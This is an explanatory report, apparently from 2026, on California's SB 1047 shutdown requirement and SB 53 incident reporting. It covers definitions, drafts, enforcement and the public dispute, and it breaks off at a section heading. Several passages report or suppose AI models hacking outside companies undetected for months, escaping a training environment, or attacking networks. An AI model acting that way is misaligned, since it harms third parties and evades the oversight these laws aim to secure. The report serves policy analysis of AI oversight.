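# California's SB 1047 shutdown requirement and SB 53 critical incident reporting

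## Background: frontier AI, the two bills and the steps of an emergency response

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California Senate bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. SB 1047 would have required the developers of such models to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 became law a year later and instead requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. In 2026, after AI models had broken into outside companies' computer systems, a California agency proposed giving the state the power to order a shutdown.

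How much any of these measures could do in an emergency depends partly on their wording, but also on what an AI model physically is and which people and offices can stop one.

### Weights and training compute

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. When a user types a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. Developers set the weights through training, in which they feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Engineers cannot reliably predict from the weights what the model will do in a new situation.

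After training, a model's weights are a set of computer files. The files are large, but a developer can copy them like any others. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model, which is why both bills have provisions on protecting weights from theft.

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. SB 53, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The model must also be general-purpose, meaning that it is trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks. A model built only to predict the weather would not qualify, however much computing went into it.

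The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to get there. SB 1047, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that minimum would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, at full theoretical speed. Real training runs are well below full speed, so a month or so is more likely.

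SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later training or other material modification by the developer, so a company that starts from an existing model must include the computing used to train that model. SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations for its "covered models", at least until 2027, but the computing also had to cost more than $100 million at market prices.

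Compute is a rough proxy for capability. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold. The threshold will become outdated as training methods change, so SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and recommend updates to the Legislature.

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train or start to train a frontier model. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

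### Where a model runs, and its life before release

Frontier models run in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips joined by very fast networks. Training a model takes a great many chips working together for weeks or months. Running a finished copy takes far fewer, sometimes a single rack, so a developer usually runs many copies at once across several sites. The developer may own these sites or rent space in them from a cloud company. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on suppliers of training compute, as Newsom noted in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). A developer based in San Francisco may well have most of its chips in other states.

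When someone uses a chatbot on a phone, the phone sends the text to a data center, where the model runs, and shows the reply. If the developer keeps the model's weights to itself, every copy runs on machines it owns or rents, so it can in principle shut them all down. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot shut down the copies that other people run on their own computers.

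A developer may also use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. Testing accounts for part of the delay. Staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities, and the developer trains the model further to correct what they find. The company also has to build products around the model and secure enough chips to serve customers, and it may prefer not to show competitors its best work too early. In the meantime, it can use the model to write software, run experiments and help develop the model's successor.

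In one respect, internal use can carry more risk than public use, because a developer may give its own model access to source code, research systems and large amounts of computing that no customer would get. Outsiders who might otherwise notice odd behavior do not know that the model exists. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so purely internal use does not trigger the report that a developer must publish with each new model. For internal use, a large frontier developer sends the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. On the three-month schedule, a company could use a model heavily for most of a quarter before any official received a summary of its risks.

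### The state offices

An ordinary bill in California needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, according to the Capitol Museum's *life cycle of a bill*. The governor can then sign it, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. The Legislature has 60 days to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. Most new laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. SB 53 followed this pattern. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025), and CalMatters (2025) reported its start date as 1 January 2026. To take effect immediately, a bill needs 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. Without those votes, a shutdown law passed in 2027 would normally not take effect until January 2028.

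The governor can also instruct state agencies by executive order, without a vote. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave agencies deadlines and questions to answer, and put no new duty on any AI company. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on AI legislation, as Newsroom America reported in *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

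The Attorney General is the state's chief law officer (California eBudget, *0820 Department of Justice*) and represents the state in court. Under SB 1047, developers would have reported safety incidents to this office. SB 53 instead makes the Attorney General the only official who can enforce the law. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). They punish a company after a breach has happened, and a court case is slow compared with the pace of an emergency.

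The Government Operations Agency, or GovOps, is a cabinet-level agency that reports to the governor, according to GovOps' *About the California Government Operations Agency*. It mostly handles the state's internal operations and is responsible for 16 departments and offices, including those for technology, personnel and general services. Before it began working on AI safety, it led the adoption of AI tools in state offices. The September 2026 executive order directed GovOps to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with the emergency services office and outside experts. It also directed GovOps to set up, by May 2027, the procedures for licensing independent verification organizations, private bodies that will check AI models for safety risks.

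The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) leads the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. It coordinates state and federal resources and the help that local governments lend one another. SB 53 added AI to its work, and developers and members of the public can now report incidents through an online portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

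### Detect, notify, decide, act

Responding to an emergency takes four steps, whether it is a chemical spill or an AI model that has escaped its developer's control. People have to detect the event, notify whoever needs to know, decide what to do, and then do it.

Detection falls mostly to the developer, because it holds the records of what its model has done. It can also be the slowest step. The September 2026 executive order refers to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) working to hack other companies and, in some instances, going undetected for months. The victim of such an attack may notice it first, but will see only an intruder in its network and may not know that an AI model is responsible.

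Notification depends on which events a developer must report and how soon. SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so any delay in detection adds to the time before notification.

To decide, a person needs enough information and the authority to choose. The choice may be hard because hospitals, banks and utilities may rely on the same model that is causing harm elsewhere. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the damage a shutdown could do to critical infrastructure. The last step, action, is the engineering work of finding and stopping the running copies of the model.

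Suppose a developer takes two days to notice that its model is attacking outside systems and another day to report it, officials take half a day to decide, and engineers take an hour to stop every copy. The attack will have lasted more than three and a half days, and an off switch that worked instantly would have shortened it by only an hour. If the developer instead stops the model as soon as it detects the problem, without waiting for the state, the day of reporting and the half day of deliberation no longer add to the delay. Much of the disagreement over these bills is about how far the public can count on developers to do that.

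SB 1047's shutdown requirement mainly concerns action, the last step of an emergency response, while SB 53 mainly concerns notification. The 2026 proposal would give the state a role in the decision.

The four steps seem a fair measure of SB 53, if not the only one, though this is debatable. The Legislature's findings in SB 53 state that prompt reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge, which is close to a description of an emergency response. However, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, describes its purpose as generating evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A law could do that well and still be of little use in an emergency.

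### Shutdown capability and shutdown authority

The capability to stop a machine is different from the authority to order it stopped. In a factory with a dangerous metal press, a worker can halt the press within a second by hitting the red button beside it, regardless of the law. A safety inspector can issue a closure order without ever touching the press, and an owner who keeps it running after that breaks the law.

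Stopping the press in an emergency takes both a working stop button and a decision to use it. If there is no button, an owner who is ordered to stop the press has to find the fuse box while it keeps running. If the button works but the owner has a deadline and believes the noise is harmless, nobody pushes it.

Shutdown capability is a company's practical ability to stop its own AI model, and shutdown authority is a government's legal power to order the company to do so. SB 1047 would have required developers to have this capability and to set out in advance when they would use it. SB 53 does not require shutdown capability or give the state shutdown authority. According to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the GovOps report of November 2026 recommends requiring companies to develop verified protocols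 for shutting down their models and allowing the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The phrase "kill switch" does not distinguish a shutdown mechanism from the authority to order its use. The September 2026 executive order used the phrase for a mechanism, which an independent verification organization would continually check. That leaves open who may order a company to use the mechanism.

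### Timeline

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 17 June 2025: experts convened by Newsom release *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), with thanks from the Governor of California (2025).
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- July 2026: OpenAI's models break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
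- 18 September 2026: Newsom signs Executive Order N-9-26.
- 18 November 2026: GovOps releases its report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond".

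## What SB 1047 would have required: the ability to shut a model down

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. The quotation is from the final, enrolled text, which the Assembly passed on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later. How much this short clause would have required depends on the definitions around it, which changed considerably between February and August.

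### Covered models and their derivatives

SB 1047 would have treated a model as a covered model if its original training exceeded 10^26 operations and $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning would have had all of a developer's duties for the new model, even if another company had trained the original.

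Developers would have estimated these costs from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with cheap chips of its own could not have avoided the bill by pointing to what it paid. From 2027 GovOps could have changed the computing thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar amounts, which would only have followed inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, presented this limit on GovOps as reassurance that the bill was not onerous. But it also meant that if new methods had let a company train a dangerous model from scratch for $40 million, GovOps could not have brought that model under the bill, however far it lowered the computing threshold.

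The bill called copies and lighter modifications of a covered model "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed after training by means other than fine-tuning, such as removing safeguards or connecting the model to new tools. They also included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, although the enrolled text seems to contain a drafting error in this part of the definition.

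In the California Legislature's draft of 3 July 2024, any copy of a covered model fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative. The enrolled text adds that the fine-tuning must have cost more than $10 million. If that text is read literally, a bank that spent $50,000 adapting a covered model to its paperwork would have created neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. At a price of $100 million per 10^26 operations, only fine-tuning runs of between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a fine-tuned derivative.

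Legislators probably did not intend this. The $10 million figure makes sense as a minimum for becoming a developer, and someone seems to have copied it into the definition of derivatives. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which covers the August version, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The bill also told courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes. A court might have found that the bank's version was itself a covered model, since most of the computing behind its weights came from a training run above both thresholds. But a developer that wanted to leave such versions running could still have argued that the bill allowed it.

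### What a full shutdown would have stopped

SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model that a developer controlled, and all derivatives that a developer controlled.

The definition includes training because a model can cause harm before its training ends. Developers often train a model by having it write and run code, and a model that escapes its training environment is already running. To shut down a finished model, the developer would have had to stop the copies its own staff used as well as those serving the public over the internet.

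The July definition covered the cessation of "any of the following", so a developer that could halt only its training runs might have claimed to meet it. The final wording, which used "all" instead of "any", was in place by the California Legislature's draft of 22 August 2024.

The bill did not define "controlled", although the scope of the shutdown requirement depended largely on that word. The clearest case is a developer that publishes its model's weights. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, copies that other people then run are outside the developer's control and the shutdown requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

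The same reasoning seems to apply to a copy that was stolen or had escaped onto machines elsewhere. The developer would have had to report the theft or escape, but probably would not have had to be able to shut that copy down. This gap makes some sense, because a developer cannot switch off a machine it cannot reach. The bill dealt with the problem earlier, by requiring reasonable cybersecurity before training began, including protection against sophisticated and well-funded attackers.

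After a shutdown, the model's weights would have stayed in storage, and the developer could have started the model again. The bill had no rule on when the developer could do so or whose agreement it needed.

### The duties attached to it

The bill would have required a developer to have the shutdown capability before it started training a model, so the developer could not have waited until it found a problem to build one. The bill did not define "promptly" or set a time limit. It also left the method to the developer, including the engineering problem of stopping every copy of a large model. It did not require a shutdown drill, although an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026 and might have asked for one.

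When carrying out a full shutdown, the developer would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined this as systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. Hospitals that used the model to sort emergency patients would presumably have qualified, but the developer would not have had to keep the model running for them or warn them. The clause mentions "particular" derivatives, which suggests that a developer could have judged them separately and perhaps left a hospital's version running for a few more hours while stopping the rest, though that would have been less than a full shutdown.

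The bill also required a written safety and security protocol that described in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". The developer would have chosen those conditions, which might have included a leak of the model's weights or an attack by the model on an outside system, or might have been limited to some much narrower case.

Other provisions limited this freedom somewhat. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to carry it out as written and put senior staff in charge of compliance, so one that promised to shut a model down in certain circumstances and then did not would have broken the law. Developers also had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

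However, a developer could have changed its protocol by following the protocol's own procedure for changes. It would have had 30 days after a material change to publish the new version. Nothing in the bill would have stopped a company from loosening its shutdown conditions during a crisis and telling the public four weeks later, although a court might well have considered this unreasonable.

A separate provision could have forced a developer, regardless of its protocol, to end nearly all use of a model. The bill would have prohibited using a covered model, or making it available to others, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The only exceptions were training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law, so the prohibition would have applied even to a company that used an unreleased model to write its own software.

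Work under a federal contract was exempt where the contract strictly conflicted with these duties.

### The companies that rent out computing power

SB 1047's second shutdown requirement would have applied to operators of large computing clusters, typically cloud companies. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have needed the capability to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate" models. The operator would also have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and keep the records for seven years.

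This would have let the company that owned the machines shut a model down if its developer could not or would not. The owner would only have needed to know which machines the developer was renting, without having to understand the model or find each copy.

The duty had a gap because its threshold was based on the computing needed to train a model, and running a finished model takes far less. A customer that rented a few racks to run a covered model might never have reached the threshold, even if the model was attacking other companies.

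The meaning of "sufficient to train" is also unclear, because the bill set no time period. Even a customer with a thousandth of the capacity of the smallest cluster the bill covered could reach 10^26 operations in about 32 years. A court or regulator would have had to settle on a reasonable interpretation.

The bill also did not state when an operator should use its shutdown capability. Earlier drafts had required the capability "in the event of an emergency", without defining an emergency or naming anyone to declare one. The enrolled text dropped the phrase. A cloud company would have had little reason to disconnect one of its largest customers on its own judgment.

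### Reporting an AI safety incident

SB 1047 would have required a developer to report each AI safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The reasonable-belief wording would have made it harder to delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished.

The bill listed four kinds of incident:

- a covered model or derivative acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
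- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the model weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, such as those that limit changes to the model
- unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm

An event on this list counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too.

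A developer would therefore have had to report a close call. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a model that could help plan a cyberattack on a power grid, the developer would probably have had to report the theft even if no blackout followed. A model that deleted a customer's files without being asked would have acted autonomously, but the developer could reasonably have concluded that this did not raise the risk of a disaster. Many possible incidents fall between these two, and the developer would have been the first to judge whether they had to be reported.

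The February draft set a lower bar than the final text for theft or escape of a covered model's weights. It treated any such event as an incident, whether or not anyone could show that the risk had risen. But it counted autonomous behavior only if there was a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", a condition the final text did not include.

The bill did not specifically require developers to monitor their models for incidents. Its closest requirement was to take reasonable care that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. This would have helped people investigate an incident more than it would have helped them detect one sooner.

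SB 1047 left it unclear what would happen after a developer filed a report. The bill did not specify what a report had to contain, set a deadline for the Attorney General to respond, or require the Attorney General to inform emergency services. Because it had no shorter deadline for imminent danger, a developer could have waited almost three days to report a model that was attacking a water utility and still have complied with the reporting clause.

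### How the drafts changed

When Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024) on 7 February 2024, its shutdown clause was broader in some ways than the final version. The Legislature's 5 June draft began to narrow the clause, and amendments over the following weeks changed most of what remained.

| Version | Whose copies had to stop | When a shutdown was compulsory | Who oversaw compliance |
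| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 February | All copies and derivatives in a person's custody, control or possession, including on rented computers | Under conditions in the developer's protocol, or by court order | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology |
| 5 June | The same, but only for original developers and cluster operators, with an exception for standard licenses | As before, and also after a mistaken safety exemption | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology |
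| 3 July | The model, and the derivatives its developer controlled | Under the developer's protocol, or by court order after harm or an imminent risk | Frontier Model Division, in GovOps, under a new board |
| Enrolled text | The model and derivatives, if the developer controlled them | Under the developer's protocol, or by a court's general power to issue injunctions | Attorney General, with GovOps and the board setting rules |

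The February definition referred to copies held by "a person", which could have meant anyone who had downloaded the model. In June the Legislature limited it to original developers and cluster operators. It also excluded models obtained under a license the owner did not grant case by case or negotiate separately, which includes most open-source licenses. By July the definition covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them, which dealt with downloaded copies more simply.

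The clause came to apply to more models, though it reached fewer copies. Under the February bill, a developer could avoid the shutdown requirement by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. The California Legislature's 8 April draft kept this rule. Its 16 April version, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed removing the exemption, and the July draft omitted it. From then on, the bill required developers to be able to shut down even covered models they were confident were harmless.

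The only provision that plainly required a developer to stop a model at a particular moment was dropped along with the exemption. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that had wrongly but in good faith declared its model safe could escape liability if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training. It also had to stop operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

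The wording about the protocol also became weaker. Until June the protocol had to describe the conditions that "would require" a full shutdown, but from July it had to describe those under which a developer "would enact" one. The practical difference may have been small, since the developer wrote the conditions both times and had to follow its own protocol, but the later wording reads more like a statement of the company's plans.

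The change of overseer mattered more for emergencies. The Frontier Model Division, a specialist office, would have received incident reports and published them in anonymized form. It would also have issued guidance on which AI events were likely to be a state of emergency and what the governor could then order. An advisory committee would have told the governor when to consider proclaiming a state of emergency.

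These provisions would have prepared the state to use its existing powers, but would not have given the governor new ones. The enrolled text does not include a Frontier Model Division or mention a state of emergency. GovOps and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have updated thresholds, set auditing rules and issued safety guidance. Incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General, whose office mainly does legal work.

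### Enforcement

The Attorney General could have sued a developer for violating the bill and asked a court for an injunction, damages, legal costs and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". An injunction is an order to do something or stop doing it.

SB 1047's largest fines would have applied to violations from 2026 onward that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. A court could have fined the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing had cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

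Cluster operators would have faced much smaller penalties, with no proof of harm required. The maximum would have been $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations.

Suppose an audit had found that a developer could not shut its model down, but no harm had occurred yet. The Attorney General probably could not have won a fine, unless the lack of a shutdown capability was itself an imminent danger. The Attorney General could still have asked for an injunction ordering the developer to build one, because the enrolled text did not make harm a condition for an injunction.

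The July draft expressly allowed a court to order a developer to modify a model, shut it down fully or delete it, but only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final version dropped both the list and the condition. A court could probably still have ordered a full shutdown, since an injunction can require a company to stop what it is doing, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes injunctions in roughly those terms. The judge would have had to be persuaded that such a drastic order was justified.

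No official could have ordered a shutdown under SB 1047 without going to court. The same was true of the February bill, which gave a court the power to order a full shutdown. The Attorney General could have demanded documents and sued. GovOps could have written rules on computing thresholds and audits, and developers would have had to consider its safety guidance. The board, with five of its nine members appointed by the governor, could have approved or blocked those rules and that guidance. The Labor Commissioner could have handled whistleblower complaints.

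The lawsuit would also have had to be based on a violation of the bill. If a developer had followed every rule and its model still caused a disaster, the Attorney General would have had to argue that continuing to use the model was now an unreasonable risk, or rely on another law.

### One model in three places

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It runs some copies in its own data center and others on machines rented from a cloud company. An insurer has spent $50,000 fine-tuning a version to process claims. The developer's engineers then discover that copies in all three places are attacking outside networks.

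SB 1047's shutdown requirement would clearly have applied to copies in the developer's own data center, because the developer controls them. The developer would have needed the capability to promptly stop those copies and any further training.

Someone else owns the rented machines, but the developer starts and stops its model on them, so on any ordinary reading it controls those copies too. The February draft had expressly mentioned rented computers. The cloud company would also have needed a way to cut the developer off, but only if the developer was renting enough computing power to train a covered model.

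Whether the developer would have had to be able to shut down the insurer's version depends on who holds the weights. Developers commonly let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. If the insurer's version ran on the developer's systems under this arrangement, the developer would have controlled it and probably would have needed that ability, despite the misplaced $10 million condition.

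The developer would still have had to decide whether to use these capabilities. On that Monday, it would have had to check the conditions in its protocol and judge whether any further use of the model posed an unreasonable risk. If the attacks had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, the developer would have had to report to the Attorney General by Thursday morning.

If the insurer instead had the weights on its own servers, the developer could not have stopped that version, and the bill would not have required it to be able to. The insurer would have had no such duty either, because spending $50,000 on fine-tuning did not make it a developer, so it would have been free to decide when to stop. If it had spent $30 million and used 3 × 10^25 operations, it would have been the developer of a new covered model and, before starting the fine-tuning, would have needed a way to shut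 that model down.

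## Why the shutdown requirement was disputed, and why SB 1047 was vetoed

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Most of the public argument over its shutdown requirement took place in open letters and opinion articles in the following months, while the Assembly considered the bill. Critics called the requirement a "kill switch", a phrase that Wiener (2024) called "evocative but misleading" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*.

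### The case for the requirement

Supporters seldom defended the shutdown requirement at length, apparently because they thought it too basic to need much defense. In his letter to two firms that invest in startups, Wiener mentioned it in passing as one of several "basic safety precautions". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, was one of the few who endorsed it directly. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) welcomed the requirement that developers keep the ability to shut their models down quickly, and approved of limiting it to models under their control. According to a note beneath the article, Wiener's office helped arrange it.

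Supporters wanted such a precaution in law for the same reasons they supported the bill as a whole. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, warned that companies were developing agents able to take significant actions without human direction. They thought catastrophic risks might emerge within years, and that companies had strong incentives to take too little care. They also stressed that the bill demanded little, since developers would not have needed a license or the government's permission to train or release a model.

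Large developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, but Wiener argued that such promises might change when a company got new leaders or faced more competition. Similarly, a developer that can stop every copy of its model today might lose that ability as it adds data centers and automated systems, unless it is required to maintain it.

### Models that anyone can download

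If a law requires a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model, including copies other people have downloaded, the only sure way to comply is not to publish the weights.

The February draft of SB 1047 created roughly this problem because its definition of shutdown was not limited to the developer's own copies. The June draft exempted most open-source models, but the California Chamber of Commerce, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, found the exemption "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". That draft's definition of shutdown also covered copies held by the operators of large computing clusters. If a bank had licensed a model's weights and run them on a cloud company's machines, the developer might have needed the ability to shut down that copy despite having no access to it.

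The committee's amendments limited the requirement to derivatives "controlled by a developer". Since the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, the limit seemed to exclude downloaded copies. The committee also explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran a model rather than into the model itself.

The criticism continued anyway. Fei-Fei Li (2024), a Stanford computer scientist and perhaps the best-known critic, predicted in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill…* that a kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". She thought programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model that might later be deleted. A day later Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made a similar objection in a letter to Wiener. Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding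 California Senate Bill 1047* that a developer would have no duty to shut down a model no longer in its possession. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, gave House Democrats the same answer on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors.

Wiener was right about the amendment's purpose, but the text was not as clear as he claimed. The July draft made control a condition only for derivatives, and listed "a covered model" separately without that condition. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed this out on 2 August, four days before Li's article appeared. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) accused opponents of making several false claims about SB 1047, but judged Li's claim more ambiguous because of the missing condition. Legislators added the condition later in August.

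Even under the July draft, however, nothing in the bill would have enabled a developer to delete files from a stranger's computer, so Li was wrong to describe programs disappearing. The more realistic danger was that developers would stop publishing their models' weights because they could not be sure of complying.

The August amendment seems to have settled this part of the dispute. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, the California House Democrats Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still opposed the bill and worried about its effect on open models, but they did not mention the kill switch.

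They were still concerned that the bill would push developers to keep capable models closed. Even without a shutdown requirement for downloaded copies, a developer would have had to take care that its model, including versions modified by others, did not create an unreasonable risk of disaster. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that support open models, objected mainly to this duty. They compared it to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, warned in a letter quoted by Fortune (2024) that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups".

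Wiener replied that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under existing law. Brookings accepted that the bill could make open release harder if a jury thought it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. It added that a jury might well think so, since people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

The amendment weakened the shutdown requirement for published models. The requirement would have applied only to the copies the developer ran itself, and anyone could have removed the safeguards from the rest. On this point the final bill was less strict for open models than for closed ones, although Andreessen Horowitz complained that SB 1047 favored closed models.

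However, the February draft could not have enabled developers to recall downloaded copies either. It could only have discouraged them from publishing their models, and the amendment removed that deterrent. The important decision about an open model would then have come before its release, as Bengio thought it should. He gave the example of an open model that nobody could recall, even though people were using it on a large scale to generate child pornography, in breach of its terms of use.

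### Users who depend on a model

Lofgren also argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups might suddenly lose access if the Attorney General ordered a shutdown. The Attorney General would have needed a court order, but a business would have lost its service just as suddenly.

Wiener's reply to Lofgren addressed only who possessed the model. He could have added that developers of closed models can already withdraw them from customers. The bill might have led developers to do so more often, but customers might have learned in advance what could lead to a shutdown, because developers would have had to publish their protocols.

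Supporters never fully answered this objection. The June text did not address how a shutdown would affect users. The enrolled bill's clause on critical infrastructure might have helped a hospital, but probably not an ordinary startup. The risk to users is a good reason to plan shutdowns carefully, perhaps with a smaller model ready to take over essential work, but a weaker reason for a developer to have no reliable way of stopping a model.

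Andreessen Horowitz also objected that hackers could exploit a kill switch much as they exploit a backdoor into encrypted messages. Any control that stops a whole service is an attractive target for hackers. But a company that runs its own servers already has ways to stop the programs on them, and the committee's amendments allowed developers to rely on such methods.

The firm also claimed that every developer would need a switch, because nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered. This is unconvincing, because a company would presumably know before training whether it was going to spend $100 million on computing.

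### An open-ended trigger

SB 1047 left each developer to write the conditions under which it would shut its model down. Critics often called the bill vague, but usually because of other provisions. Andreessen Horowitz objected to the definition of artificial intelligence. Along with Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, it also objected to the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks. Legislators later replaced this standard with "reasonable care", which courts have interpreted for centuries, but they still left the shutdown conditions to developers.

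Bengio considered this flexibility a strength and wrote that the bill was deliberately not prescriptive. Developers know their own models best, and a list of triggers written in 2024 might soon have been out of date. But he wrote in the same article that companies should not be allowed to "grade their own homework". An auditor and the Attorney General could have checked whether a developer followed its protocol, but the developer would still have decided how serious a problem had to be before it shut the model down.

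In an emergency, the developer's conditions for a shutdown would probably have mattered more than the wording the critics attacked. A developer with very narrow conditions could have kept a dangerous model running for days and still followed its protocol.

### Acting before any demonstrated harm

Lofgren thought there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, while discrimination and misinformation were already causing harm. She cited a federal report from July 2024 that advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now. She wrote that the science of AI safety was at an early stage and that developers lacked standard tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm. She and seven other House Democrats from California repeated much of this in a letter dated 15 August, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back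 on California's AI bill* (2024).

Wiener replied by pointing to evidence that the danger was approaching. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Lofgren and Eshoo answered that governments could better deal with such weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them.

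Lofgren also claimed the bill would make companies follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. An earlier draft had required developers to implement such guidance, but by the time she wrote, the bill only required them to consider it. A federal agency had published draft guidance in July.

Her argument about immature science was a better objection to the bill's testing duties than to the shutdown requirement. A developer needs a good test to know whether its model can help design a pathogen, and may need one to decide whether to shut the model down, but it can stop the programs running on its own machines without one. If developers wait for a disaster before building a way to stop their models, they will not have one during the first disaster. Controls on laboratory equipment would not help against a model attacking computer networks.

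### OpenAI's preference for federal rules

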